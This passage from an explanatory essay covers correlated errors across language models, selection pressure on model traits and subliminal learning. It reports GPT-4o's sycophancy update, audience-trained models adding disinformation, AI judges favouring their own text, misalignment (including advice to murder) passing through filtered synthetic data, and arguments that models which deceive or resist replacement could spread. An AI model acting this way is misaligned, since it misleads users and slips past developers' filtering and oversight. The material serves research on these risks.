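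Buying models from different companies does little to make their errors differ. On HELM, Kim and colleagues found that, after controlling for accuracy, having the same developer raised a pair's agreement on errors by only about 2 percentage points. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 points more. In one unusual case, a Google model and one from the company Writer were both wrong on about 22 percent of all questions and gave the same wrong answer on 99.9 percent of those. The researchers knew of no publicly stated link between the two.

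Some of this similarity probably comes from the questions. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so a baseline that assumes models choose among them at random is too low. If an answer key is wrong, accurate models will agree on an "error" that is actually correct, which could help explain why better models agree more. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter baseline. For each pair of models, it uses all the other models to estimate how often two wrong answers to a given question would match, so an error that every model makes does not count as a special similarity between the two. Such an error is still just as harmful to someone relying on a second opinion, whatever its cause.

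*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found signs of such traps in a small test. GPT-4.1 and three Claude models answered 46 difficult science questions, six of which all four got wrong. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model both missed a question, both tended to be confident. There were too few shared errors to establish that the two companies' models chose the same wrong option more often than chance, but confidence and agreement together did not guarantee a correct answer.

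Forecasts show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. The correlation was 0.78 after excluding questions whose answers might have leaked into the training data. If three equally good forecasters have errors with correlation r, averaging their forecasts leaves (1 + 2r)/3 of a single forecaster's error variance. At r = 0.77, averaging removes only 15 percent of the variance, so the three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. The paper cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters, and at 0.2 averaging would remove 53 percent. The comparison is rough because the human figures come from other research, and outcomes that surprise everyone raise the correlation for both people and models.

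Evidence on open-ended writing is more disputed. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) gave more than 70 models prompts with no single right answer and reported that different companies' models responded very similarly, sometimes with long identical passages. It treated answers to the same prompt as convergent when their similarity score passed thresholds such as 0.8, and used answers to unrelated prompts as the comparison. Schaeffer and Miranda's team objected that any two answers to the same prompt share a topic and a format. In their data, 20 to 32 percent of pairs that expressed different ideas passed 0.8. Pairs in the original study passed it two to three times as often, so shared topic and format don't explain all of the similarity. Neither study measured how similar people's answers to the same prompts would be.

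The critique also found that changing the prompt reliably increased variety, so some of the sameness is a default that users can change. This is less worrying than if the models had lost the alternatives. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) studied facts rather than metaphors in *Epistemic Diversity and Knowledge Collapse in Large Language Models*, examining the claims that 27 models made about 155 topics related to 12 countries. Newer models made more varied claims than older ones, but larger models made less varied claims than smaller ones, and a basic web search turned up more variety than the models did.

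These studies mostly describe models that companies have since replaced. The newest models in Kim and colleagues' hiring experiments date from 2024. If the link between higher accuracy and shared errors has continued, today's models make fewer errors than the ones studied, but a larger proportion of those errors are shared between models.

### Insurance and its price

The case for diversity resembles the case for insurance, in that it is worth accepting somewhat worse models to avoid a failure that affects all of them. Two models with independent errors make no fewer mistakes on average than two with identical errors, but they are less likely to both be wrong at once, and users can notice a mistake when the answers disagree. Relying on one model carries a risk like that faced by Irish farmers in the 1840s, who depended heavily on one variety of potato and lost most of the crop to a single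 disease.

Whether it is worth keeping several models as insurance against failure depends on how different they are. Suppose that pooling data, money and safety testing in one model would cut its error rate from 20 to 10 percent. Two separate models with 20 percent error rates would both be wrong less than 10 percent of the time only if the correlation between their errors were below 0.375, because 0.04 + 0.16 × 0.375 = 0.10. Above that correlation, the single model would fail less often than the two would fail together. The high correlations found so far therefore weaken the case for adding more brands, but they strengthen the case for models that differ in their data or training.

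In one version of Kim and colleagues' simulated job market, each of 20 firms interviewed the top quarter of the same applicants. If the firms had chosen independently at random, 0.3 percent of applicants would have got no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 percent got none, and if all the firms had shared one model, 75 percent would have got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, but a good applicant whom the models misjudged would have had no other firm to apply to.

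When each firm could hire only one person and had to replace any applicant who declined, a shared model no longer reduced the number of people hired. Those who were hired got jobs they liked better, because the favourites received many offers and could choose. Sending out many applications helped less under a shared model. Applying to 30 firms instead of one made an applicant about twice as likely to find a job, compared with seven times as likely when firms chose at random. The firms did best with the latest models, whose accuracy outweighed their similarity. Among the language-model markets, firms did worst when they all used the same randomly chosen model.

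May's criterion is another argument for having few models, because under it each additional interacting species makes a system less likely to be stable. Concentration may also help safety work, since evaluators can test three models more thoroughly than three hundred, and a developer who repairs a fault in a widely used model protects all its users at once. But a fault that the tests miss also reaches all those users. Concentration is therefore most attractive for dealing with faults that developers know how to find, such as a tendency to give dangerous instructions, while diversity is more attractive for dealing with faults that nobody has thought to test for.

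Using a diversity of models protects against hidden faults only if the models that check one another do not share those faults. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models. This method overrated models less accurate than the grader, especially those from the same company, because it marked wrong answers as correct when they matched the grader's own. They recommend that leaderboards routinely publish the correlations between models' errors. Leaderboards already have the answers needed to calculate these correlations, and buyers could use them to choose a second model that rarely repeats the first one's mistakes.

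## What users and graders select for

The people and models that choose among a lineage's outputs push it in particular directions, while sampling errors do not. A user clicks thumbs-up on one answer, an artist enlarges one of four pictures, or a filter drops web pages that score badly, and the outputs that are chosen or kept are more likely to reach the next model's training data. This is selection, and it requires that outputs vary, that some enter the training data more often than others, and that the next model inherits what made them different. It can happen without anyone intending it, since a user who picks the friendlier of two answers usually isn't thinking about the next model.

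### The Price equation

In 1970 George Price, a former chemist who had taken up evolutionary theory in London, published an equation that splits any change in the average of a trait into a part that comes from selection and a part that comes from everything else. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, explains it in terms of parents and offspring. For AI models, the parents can be the outputs of one model and the offspring the outputs of the model trained on them. Let z be the amount of the trait in an output, for example 1 if an answer flatters the user and 0 if it doesn't. Let f be the output's relative fitness, meaning its share of the offspring divided by its share of the parents, so that f averages 1. Let Δz be the difference between the offspring's trait and the parent's. Then

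change in the average of z = Cov(f, z) + E(f × Δz)

where Cov is the covariance and E the average over all parents. The covariance is selection. It is positive when outputs with more of the trait leave more copies. E(f × Δz) is transmission, and it differs from zero when copies differ systematically from their originals, as they do if training exaggerates a habit or dilutes it.

The proof starts from the offspring's average, E(f(z + Δz)). Subtracting the parents' average, E(z), leaves E(fz) − E(z) + E(f × Δz). Because f averages 1, E(fz) − E(z) is the covariance of f and z.

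*Studying Language Change Using Price Equation and Pólya-urn Dynamics* notes that the Price equation applies to learning and culture as well as to genes, and that the share of one type in a population is a special case of an average trait. Critics find the equation too general to be useful. Van Veelen and colleagues compared using it to a footballer explaining that his team will win by scoring more goals than the other side. Gardner accepts that the equation predicts nothing without further assumptions, but values it as a definition of selection.

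A researcher can apply the definition to AI models by measuring how common a trait is among all candidate outputs, among the chosen outputs, and among the outputs of the model trained on the chosen ones. The difference between the first two frequencies is selection, and the difference between the last two is transmission. In a single round, some of the apparent selection is due to chance. Gardner separates selection from this chance effect, called drift, by using each parent's expected fitness instead of its actual fitness.

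### A trait that wins six choices in ten

Suppose a share p of a model's answers flatter the user, and users compare answers two at a time. When only one of the two flatters, it wins with probability w. The winners train the next model, which reproduces them exactly. A fraction p² of the pairs contain two flattering answers and a fraction 2p(1 − p) contain one, so the next model's share is

p² + 2p(1 − p)w = p + p(1 − p)(2w − 1)

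Copying is exact here, so the covariance term in Price's equation accounts for the whole change. This term equals the trait's variance, p(1 − p), times the difference in fitness between flattering and plain answers, 2w − 1. Selection therefore works slowly on a trait that is very rare or nearly universal.

A preference of w = 0.6 is mild, since users still pick the plain answer in four mixed pairs out of ten. Even so, a trait that starts at 5 percent reaches 25 percent after 10 rounds, 71 percent after 20 and 96 percent after 30, and it keeps rising towards 100 percent.

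Real data hold the trait back. If a fraction m of the training data is real and the trait has a 5 percent share there, the next share is

0.05m + (1 − m)[p + p(1 − p)(2w − 1)]

and the trait settles at a level that depends on m and w.

| Real data in training | w = 0.55 | w = 0.6 | w = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6% | 6% | 8% |
| 30% | 6% | 9% | 20% |
| 20% | 8% | 15% | 45% |
| 10% | 19% | 50% | 74% |
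| 5% | 52% | 75% | 88% |

If an answer with the trait beats one without it 60 percent of the time (w = 0.6), cutting the real data from 30 to 10 percent of the total raises the trait's share from about 9 percent to 50 percent. The rise is steep because choosing between pairs multiplies a rare trait's share by nearly 2w, or 1.2. In the simple model built on May's equations, a fault grows if gs exceeds 1, where s is the synthetic share of the data and g is the factor by which each pass exaggerates the fault. Here g is 2w, so the trait grows once real data fall below a sixth of the total. Choosing between two answers can never multiply a trait's share by more than 2, and with half the data real, even a trait that won every comparison would settle at 22 percent. Choosing the best of K answers can multiply a rare trait's share by up to K.

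Transmission can also oppose selection. Suppose the developer rewrites a random tenth of the flattering answers before training. When the trait is at 5 percent, selection adds 0.95 percentage points and the rewriting removes about 0.6. With no real data, the trait then settles at 44 percent instead of 100, and rewriting more than a sixth of the flattering answers eliminates it. These results assume that students otherwise pick up their teachers' traits faithfully, which experiments would have to test separately.

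### What repeated curation does to a model

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyses this kind of loop in general. One of its examples is Midjourney, an image generator that offers four pictures for each prompt. Users enlarge the one they like, and the public dataset JourneyDB contains only enlarged pictures. In the paper's model, every output x has a reward r(x), and users pick it from K candidates with probability proportional to e^r(x). A w of 0.6 corresponds to a reward difference of 0.41.

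If the model trains only on the chosen outputs, the average of e^r rises in each round by at least

((K − 1)/K) × Var(e^r)/e^r*

where r* is the highest reward that any output can have. Variation in reward drives the improvement, and the improvement uses it up. In the end only outputs with the highest reward remain. Outputs that tie for first place can all survive in the theory, but in practice drift would thin them out.

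When K is very large, t rounds of such picking have exactly the same effect as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method of training a model to score well on human judgements. RLHF penalizes the model for moving away from its starting point. In the curated loop, the strength of that penalty is in effect 1/t, so it weakens with every round. Having more candidates also makes the favored trait spread faster. In the flattery example, choosing from a very large number of answers would take the trait past 50 percent in the 8th round instead of the 16th.

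Ferbach and colleagues tested this on an image generator trained on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes. In each round they generated 50,000 images and kept 2,500, favouring those that a classifier rated as likely to be airplanes. Within ten rounds the output had collapsed to airplanes. In a second test, they favoured images that the classifier labelled with high confidence, whatever their class. The mix of classes still became steadily more uneven, because some classes are easier to recognise than others. When two-thirds of the training data were real, the classes stayed roughly even while the reward rose and then levelled off.

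Their proof that such a mixture stays close to the real data requires a synthetic share below 1/K. This is the same condition, gs < 1, with g at its maximum of K. With four candidates, as in Midjourney, the synthetic share must be below 25 percent. This limit covers the worst case, and the share can be much larger when preferences are weak.

Users do not always choose honestly. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, consider a company that pays people to pick bad outputs on a rival's platform. Whether the rival's model still improves depends on the covariance between the genuine rewards and the hostile ones. If the two agree well enough, the attack fails. In the pairwise example, suppose a trait wins 40 percent of mixed pairs among honest users, while hostile users always choose it. The trait spreads if more than a sixth of users are hostile.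 Overturning a stronger honest preference takes more hostile users. If the trait won only 10 percent of honest choices, more than 44 percent of users would have to be hostile.

Wei and Zhang simulated users with a fixed ranking of the CIFAR-10 image classes, then reversed 20 percent of the recorded preferences. Random reversals did limited and erratic damage. When an algorithm chose the most damaging reversals, the generator ended up producing mainly the classes that users liked least. Adding real images moved the output back towards the natural mix of classes but not towards what users wanted, so real data can protect a model's accuracy without preserving its users' influence over it.

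### Other models and changing tastes

When a single model trains on its own outputs and honest users curate them, more curation always makes the outputs more appealing to those users. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* shows that this can fail when two models train on each other's outputs. In the experiment, one image generator's users preferred warm colours and the other's preferred cool ones. The researchers raised the share of curated images in the warm model's training data from 50 to 60 percent. When at most 30 percent of the synthetic images in that data came from the cool model, the average reward for the warm model's users rose. With a larger share, the reward fell, because much of the extra curated material reflected the other group's taste.

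Curation can lower quality even when tastes don't conflict. Suppose curation of a text model adds one unit of quality but removes one unit of some side feature, such as visual detail. An image model trains on the text, and every unit of detail in its input adds 1.5 units of quality to what comes back. The final effect on quality is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, even though each curated text was better than the one it replaced. A numerical example in the paper has the same final effect, but repeated training in that example would never settle because one eigenvalue of its loop is about −1.6. The simpler loop described here does settle.

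There is little evidence for such reversals in language models. In the paper's test, two small models, a summariser and a paraphraser, trained entirely on each other's material, and their scores on their own tasks hardly changed.

Users' preferences may also change in response to the models. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studies the case where preferences move a little in each round towards whatever the model is producing. Without real data, any output with a large enough early lead can then permanently dominate, so the outcome depends on history as well as on users' initial preferences. In one experiment, airplanes went from about 10 percent of images to over 95 percent in 20 rounds when users started out preferring them, and cats took over when users started out preferring cats.

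But this experiment provides little evidence about shifting tastes. Preferences moved only 1 percent of the way towards the model's output per round, or at most 18 percent over 20 rounds. They also started out centred on the eventual winner. Constant preferences would have produced much the same result, as they did for Ferbach and colleagues. The theory is more important, and its main prediction is that early accidents can become permanent.

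With 90 percent real data, the classes stayed close to even whichever preference users started with. The proof that only one outcome is possible does not cover this case, because for choices as sharp as those in the experiment it requires a synthetic share below about one part in ten billion. The proof's bounds are very loose, so the practical limit is unknown.

Choosing the real data carefully also helped. Wei and colleagues wanted each of four classes to keep at least an 8 percent share. A mix of real images weighted towards the classes that needed support achieved this when only a third of the training data were real, while an even mix failed even when half were real.

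### The sycophancy episode

A trait that users prefer can be bad for them. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning more likely to affirm what a user believes or wants even when it is false or harmful. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

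Selection acted at two levels. During training, users' clicks probably favoured agreeable answers. Before the release, OpenAI tried the finished model on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, but some of its expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and followed the users' judgement, so its final check relied on much the same preference that had helped cause the problem.

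OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday, April 27, and began restoring the old version the next day. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it blamed the sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback. The case is good evidence that selection by users can produce a trait that the developer explicitly discourages. It is weaker evidence about the clicks in particular, because OpenAI changed several things at once without isolating their effects.

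Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this should happen. Suppose a system draws N answers to a question and keeps the one with the highest reward. Let g be 1 for a sycophantic answer and 0 for any other, and let U be the fraction of the model's answers that score no higher than this one. Then

change in sycophancy = N × Cov(g, U^(N−1))

This is the selection term of the Price equation, and for N = 2 with no tied scores it reduces to the pairwise formula p(1 − p)(2w − 1). It also implies that selection has very little effect on a model that almost never endorses a false belief.

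Shapira and colleagues tested the sign of the covariance with factual questions in which a user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first reply. For each question, they generated 64 answers that gave in to the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. The answers that gave in scored higher on average on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions, and the corrections scored higher on the rest. Picking the highest-scoring of N answers made sycophancy more common on the first group of questions as N grew, and less common on the second. A model that had been through full reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than its predecessor without it.

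Shapira and colleagues suspect that the problem is worst when the person who asked the question also judges the answer, because someone with a mistaken belief is likely to prefer an answer that agrees with it. ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons collect ratings this way. The conjecture would be simple to test. One group could write the questions and rate the answers, and a second group could rate the same answers for comparison.

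They also calculated the smallest penalty on agreement that stops training from increasing sycophancy. For each question with a false premise it is

(1/β) × log(m₁/m₀)

or zero if that is negative. Here β is the strength of the optimisation, and m₁ and m₀ are the averages of e^(βr) over the answers that agree with the user and those that correct the user. The catch is that the developer needs a reliable detector of agreement, and models under training tend to exploit a detector's mistakes.

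### Competing for an audience

Advertisers, politicians and influencers have strong reasons to train models on whatever wins attention. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) simulated this with two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. For each item, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people with different personalities, all played by GPT-4o mini, chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the version the majority preferred. In a variant, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

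The trained models usually beat their untrained versions, winning up to 57.5% of the time. They also behaved worse on 18 of 20 measurements, despite instructions to stay truthful. The table shows the share of messages that GPT-4o judged to have each problem, before training and after the training variant with comments.

| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
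| Misrepresented products | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The paper's most striking figure is a 188.6 percent increase in disinformation, from 1.7 to 4.8 percent of Qwen's posts. Llama's posts became more accurate on the same task, so competing for an audience does not always make posts less truthful. The simulated audience was at least somewhat realistic. When El and Zou tested pairs of sales pitches on people, the participants preferred the trained Llama's version in 520 of 925 comparisons.

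It is less certain that selection caused the increases. Under the simpler training method, Qwen's sales pitches won barely more often than before, yet its rate of misrepresentation rose from 0.9 to 1.4 percent. Training on any set of its own pitches might have had a similar effect. Researchers could use the Price equation to check this directly by counting false claims in the winning and losing messages before any training. If the winners contain no more false claims than the losers, the rise must come from transmission.

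### When models do the choosing

Models increasingly act as judges, and several studies have found that they favour text written by models. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) tested language models as recruiters and found that they consistently preferred résumés they had written to those written by people, even after the researchers controlled for quality. Larger models showed a stronger preference. In the word-association tests of *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), models overwhelmingly linked good qualities to their own names, companies and chief executives rather than to those of competitors. That paper also considers whether a model that rates its own writing highly is responding to its style rather than its authorship.

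If every model favoured only its own text, model families that graded their own training data would tend to become less alike. A taste shared by all models would push every family in the same direction, so a second company's grader would not correct the first one's bias. Comparing a model's own résumés with human ones cannot separate the two cases, because either bias could make the model prefer its own. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) tested different judges on text from different writers, and found a common preference for machine-written text with no detectable extra preference for the judge's own.

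A shared preference of this kind would also reduce the real data that limit selection. Visokay and colleagues estimated that 24 percent of web pages contain AI-generated or AI-edited text. If a grader compared random pairs of pages and chose the machine-written page in 60 percent of mixed pairs (w = 0.6), the pairwise formula gives a share of about 28 percent after one round of filtering. Actual filters use cut-off scores, and many remove the low-quality marketing pages where machine-written text is common, so filtering could raise or lower the share. Developers could measure the effect by running a filter on pages whose authorship they know.

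### Natural selection or breeding

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, made the best-known general argument about selection and AI in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Natural selection occurs when individuals differ, they pass on their differences, and some of the differences affect how many copies survive. Hendrycks argues that AI systems meet these conditions because developers build new systems from successful old ones. He also argues that competition between companies and between armies rewards whoever hands over more work to AI with less supervision. He expects systems that deceive people, gain influence or resist replacement to tend to last longer and spread further as a result. He calls such traits selfish in the sense that genes are called selfish, meaning that they spread at others' expense, even if the system has no selfish feelings.

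Before El and Zou trained their two models, 7.8 percent of Llama's social media posts contained disinformation, compared with 1.7 percent of Qwen's. Llama also misrepresented products in 2.3 percent of its sales pitches, compared with 0.9 percent for Qwen. Selection could act on these differences, but we can't tell from the rates alone which model it would favor. False claims could help a model spread if customers never check them, but hurt it if they do. Training can also change a model's rates, as it did when it raised Qwen's disinformation rate on social media to 4.8 percent.

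The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich replied to Hendrycks in *The Selfish Machine?* (2024). They accept that AI development meets the minimal definition of natural selection, but compare it to the domestication of wolves, which did not become more ruthless when people chose which of them could breed. They add that developers choose with foresight and can select for obedience and harmlessness if developers and their customers want those traits. *Extreme Self-Preference* also says that AI models have not faced the competitive pressures that shaped living things, though the models it tested favoured themselves.

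Breeding is the better description of how companies make models today, but breeders get the traits they select for and any others that come with them. People bred pugs for flat faces and got dogs that struggle to breathe. The sycophantic version of GPT-4o similarly came from deliberate selection with a poor measure of success. Breeders can, however, remove a faulty model, which a natural population cannot do for itself. OpenAI noticed the sycophancy within days and withdrew the model. This remedy works for conspicuous faults, but a trait that makes answers slightly more persuasive and slightly less true might never prompt a withdrawal.

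Selection among models can also oppose selection among outputs. Suppose two models are used equally, and 20 percent of one's answers and 60 percent of the other's are sycophantic, for an average of 40 percent. Customers notice, and the less sycophantic model's share rises to 60 percent, which alone would lower the average to 36 percent. Meanwhile, each company trains its next version on the winners of pairwise choices in which a sycophantic answer beats a non-sycophantic one with probability w = 0.6. This raises the two rates to 23.2 and 64.8 percent, and the new average is 39.8 percent. At the level of the market, the training inside each company is biased transmission, and here it cancels nearly all of the benefit of customers switching models.

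The experiments on curation and audiences show traits spreading because they please whoever does the selecting. None shows the kind of selfishness that worries Hendrycks most, in which a system acts to preserve or copy itself. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that if advanced systems went feral, reproducing and competing without human supervision, natural selection would fully apply to them and could make them very dangerous. Their disagreement is therefore mostly about how much control over selection people will keep.

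## Traits passed on through synthetic data

In subliminal learning, a student model acquires a trait of its teacher from training data with no visible relation to that trait. This can happen even when nobody selects for the trait, and developers who rely on reading and filtering the teacher's outputs may miss it. If they do, whether the trait persists in later models depends on how faithfully each student copies its teacher and on whether each new model starts from a clean base model.

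### Owls, numbers and misalignment

In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (Nature, April 2026), Cloud, Le and colleagues instructed GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, to love owls and think about them all the time. They had the model continue lists of numbers 30,000 times and discarded every answer that broke a strict numbers-only format. Then they fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano, without the instruction about owls, on 10,000 of the remaining answers. When asked for its favourite animal, the copy named the owl more than 60 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent before training.

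The controls link this change to the teacher's preference. Students trained on numbers from an uninstructed copy of the model showed no comparable shift, and numbers from teachers that favoured other animals did not increase students' preference for owls. In the main experiment, preferences for all ten animals and trees transferred. In the open models Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 4B, preferences for only some animals did.

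Harmful traits transferred too. Earlier research had found that fine-tuning a model on insecure code can make it broadly misaligned, so that it gives harmful answers to unrelated questions. Cloud and colleagues made such a teacher from GPT-4.1, had it generate numbers, and removed 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666. A student trained on the remaining numbers gave misaligned answers to neutral questions almost 10 percent of the time. The original GPT-4.1 never did, and students of aligned teachers did so less than 1 percent of the time.

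In a more realistic version, the misaligned teacher wrote out its reasoning for school mathematics problems. A filter removed 56 percent of this teacher's output, discarding wrong answers and anything a GPT-4.1 judge flagged as suspicious. The student trained on the rest still gave misaligned answers about 8 percent of the time, and some of them recommended murder.

Cloud and colleagues also checked whether their filters had missed hints of the trait. A language model that tried to identify the trait from the data did no better than chance. Putting the examples in a model's prompt, instead of training it on them, did not transfer the trait. Much of the signal lay in the order of the numbers, since shuffling them greatly weakened the transfer.

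### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain the effect. Suppose teacher and student start with identical weights, and training moves the teacher's weights by a small step εu. Here u is the direction that most quickly lowers some loss, for example one that rewards answers about owls. The student then learns to match the teacher's outputs on unrelated inputs. Let J be the table of how much each output changes when each weight changes slightly. The teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about εJu, so with a squared-error loss the student's own step is proportional to JᵀJu. The overlap between the two steps is proportional to

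u · JᵀJu = |Ju|² ≥ 0

averaged over the inputs. The student therefore moves in the teacher's direction or, at worst, at right angles to it. Unless the overlap is exactly zero, a small enough step also lowers the loss that rewards owls, although none of the student's data mention them.

If the teacher and student start from different weights, their outputs already differ before the teacher acquires the trait, and this difference largely determines the student's update. To a first approximation, the student's weights change as if the teacher had never acquired the trait.

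The theorem covers one small training step on the teacher's complete, unfiltered outputs, while the experiments used many steps on filtered samples. It also gives no minimum size for the effect. But its condition of shared starting weights fits what Cloud and colleagues saw when they paired different models. Among four OpenAI models, only GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o passed preferences to each other, and an OpenAI developer has said that those two share their starting weights. GPT-4.1 nano and Qwen2.5-7B did not reliably influence each other.

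A student model can acquire a teacher's hidden traits even if the two started with different weights. Cloud and colleagues tested this with small classifiers of handwritten digits, first training the student to imitate the untrained teacher. Some transfer then occurred, even when the two networks had different architectures. Developers who distil a rival's model might therefore make their own more likely to acquire its hidden traits, though nobody has shown this for large language models.

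*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes a more specific mechanism. A steering vector is a direction in a model's internal activity that produces a certain behaviour when researchers add it. According to the paper, the teacher's instruction acts much like a steering vector, and the student learns this vector because it helps predict the teacher's numbers. Preferences for animals that steering could not make the model favour, such as raccoons and giraffes, also failed to transfer. One model's vector was also less useful for predicting another model's numbers, which would explain why transfer between models is weak.

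### Ordinary sentences

Few developers train on lists of random numbers, so it matters whether ordinary prose can also pass on traits. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) instructed copies of GPT-4.1 nano to love a particular animal, then had them paraphrase 1,000 sentences unrelated to animals. The training data included only paraphrases that a second model scored above 0.95 out of 1 for keeping the original meaning. Models trained on paraphrases from the dolphin-loving copy chose dolphins 19.1 percentage points more often than models trained on paraphrases from an uninstructed copy. The effect was 11.1 points for eagles, 2 to 3 points for elephants and wolves, and too small to distinguish from chance for owls.

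Gisler and colleagues then gave the teachers sentences that insulted their favourite animal, such as ones calling dolphins vicious bullies. Training on faithful paraphrases of these insults still raised students' preference for dolphins by 18.1 points and for eagles by 12.8. When an uninstructed copy paraphrased the same insults, its students' preferences barely changed, so mentioning the animal often was not enough to produce the effect. Of the accepted dolphin sentences that the researchers rechecked, seven (0.3 percent) softened the insult. No people rated the paraphrases systematically, and the study covers only one model and one kind of trait.

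Models can pass on useful skills in the same way. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a copy of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B that had learned to count letters wrote answers to general instructions. A second copy that trained on these answers got better at counting letters, while a control student stayed at the original accuracy of 26.6 percent.

### The dispute over low-rank training

Most experiments with open models fine-tune them by low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. LoRA freezes a table of weights W and adds a learned correction BA, where the rank r is the number of columns in B and rows in A. For a table of 4,000 by 4,000 weights, LoRA at rank 1 adjusts 8,000 numbers, compared with 16 million in full fine-tuning.

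Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the transfer of animal preferences was strongest at middle LoRA ranks and disappeared under full fine-tuning. Transfer also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. One student named the wolf in 9 percent of its answers before training. After training, it did so in 50 percent of answers with the system prompt used in training and 13 percent with a blank one. The researchers concluded that subliminal learning is a fragile by-product of particular settings.

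In November, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) replied in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* that the best learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, depends on the rank. When they tuned it separately for each rank, the peak at middle ranks disappeared and transfer fell steadily as rank rose. With 25,800 examples from a teacher that preferred cats, the student named the cat 87 percent of the time at rank 1 and 3 percent of the time under full fine-tuning.

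Feng and colleagues attribute this to regularization, meaning anything that restricts how freely a model can fit its training data. High-rank students that had barely acquired the preference acquired it strongly when the researchers penalised large changes to the weights. Adding new examples also strengthened the transfer, but repeating the same ones did not have the same effect. Full fine-tuning needed orders of magnitude more data than training at rank 2. Regularization plausibly helps because a restricted student cannot memorise the numbers in detail, and a general shift towards cats is a simple way to predict them better. These figures are on the high side for each setting because Feng and colleagues reported results at the learning rate that gave the strongest transfer while leaving the student coherent.

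Low-rank training therefore strengthens subliminal learning but is not necessary for it. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, observed it under full fine-tuning in a model with 160 million weights. The finding about distinct examples also means that full fine-tuning on very large synthetic datasets might still pass on traits, though nobody has published a test at that scale.

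### Transfer between architectures

Tang and colleagues also produced the best evidence that teacher and student don't strictly need to share a base model for a trait to pass between them. They used two families of open research models, Pythia and OLMo, whose members differ in known ways. They had teachers that favoured an animal write numbers, then trained students on those numbers under many settings. The table shows the share of students that gave the animal a higher probability than any control student did. The last column gives the median gain among those students.

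| Teacher and student | Students above all controls | Median gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia, different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, different starting weights and data | 37% | 2.5 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Chance cannot explain the results in any of these rows, but transfer between different models was usually small. In Pythia, the strongest transfer often came after long training that also damaged the student's language. Transfer between two models could also be much stronger in one direction than in the other.

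The signal was sometimes simpler than the earlier experiments suggested. Tang and colleagues counted how often each number came first in a teacher's answers, then built new lists by drawing numbers at random with those frequencies. These lists preserved 40 to 92 percent of the transfer between copies of the same model in Pythia, and 5 to 36 percent in OLMo. Cloud and colleagues had found that order mattered much more in GPT-4.1 nano, so the form of the signal probably varies between models.

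Transfer was more consistent in on-policy distillation, where the student writes the text and the teacher supplies its probability for every possible next token. In 26 of 30 pairs of different models, the teacher passed on a preference for bears. But the teacher's probabilities include one for the word "bear", even when the text never mentions bears. When Tang and colleagues left animal names out of one version of this training, almost nothing passed from a Pythia model with 160 million weights to one with 410 million.

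Ordinary text can also carry opinions between model families. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* describes transferring positive sentiment towards Catholicism, New York City and Stalin through normal-looking text. Feng and colleagues note that data of this kind kept subtle traces of the preference, which people and language models could often identify by reading it. The transfer is therefore closer to a filter missing faint hints than to a meaningless signal carrying the preference.

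### Ten generations of owls

These experiments stop after one student. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) followed a trait through successive students. The researchers fine-tuned a copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 90 examples whose answers all named the owl, then had it continue 30,000 lists of numbers. They kept only answers made up of digits and punctuation. They then trained a fresh copy of the original model on those answers and had it write the numbers for the next copy, continuing for ten generations in each of three chains.

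They measured the trait by the share of answers about animals that mentioned owls and by a probe of the model's internal activity. To build the probe for each chain, they took the average difference in activity between the original model and the owl-loving teachers of the other two chains. They then measured how far each student had moved in that direction.

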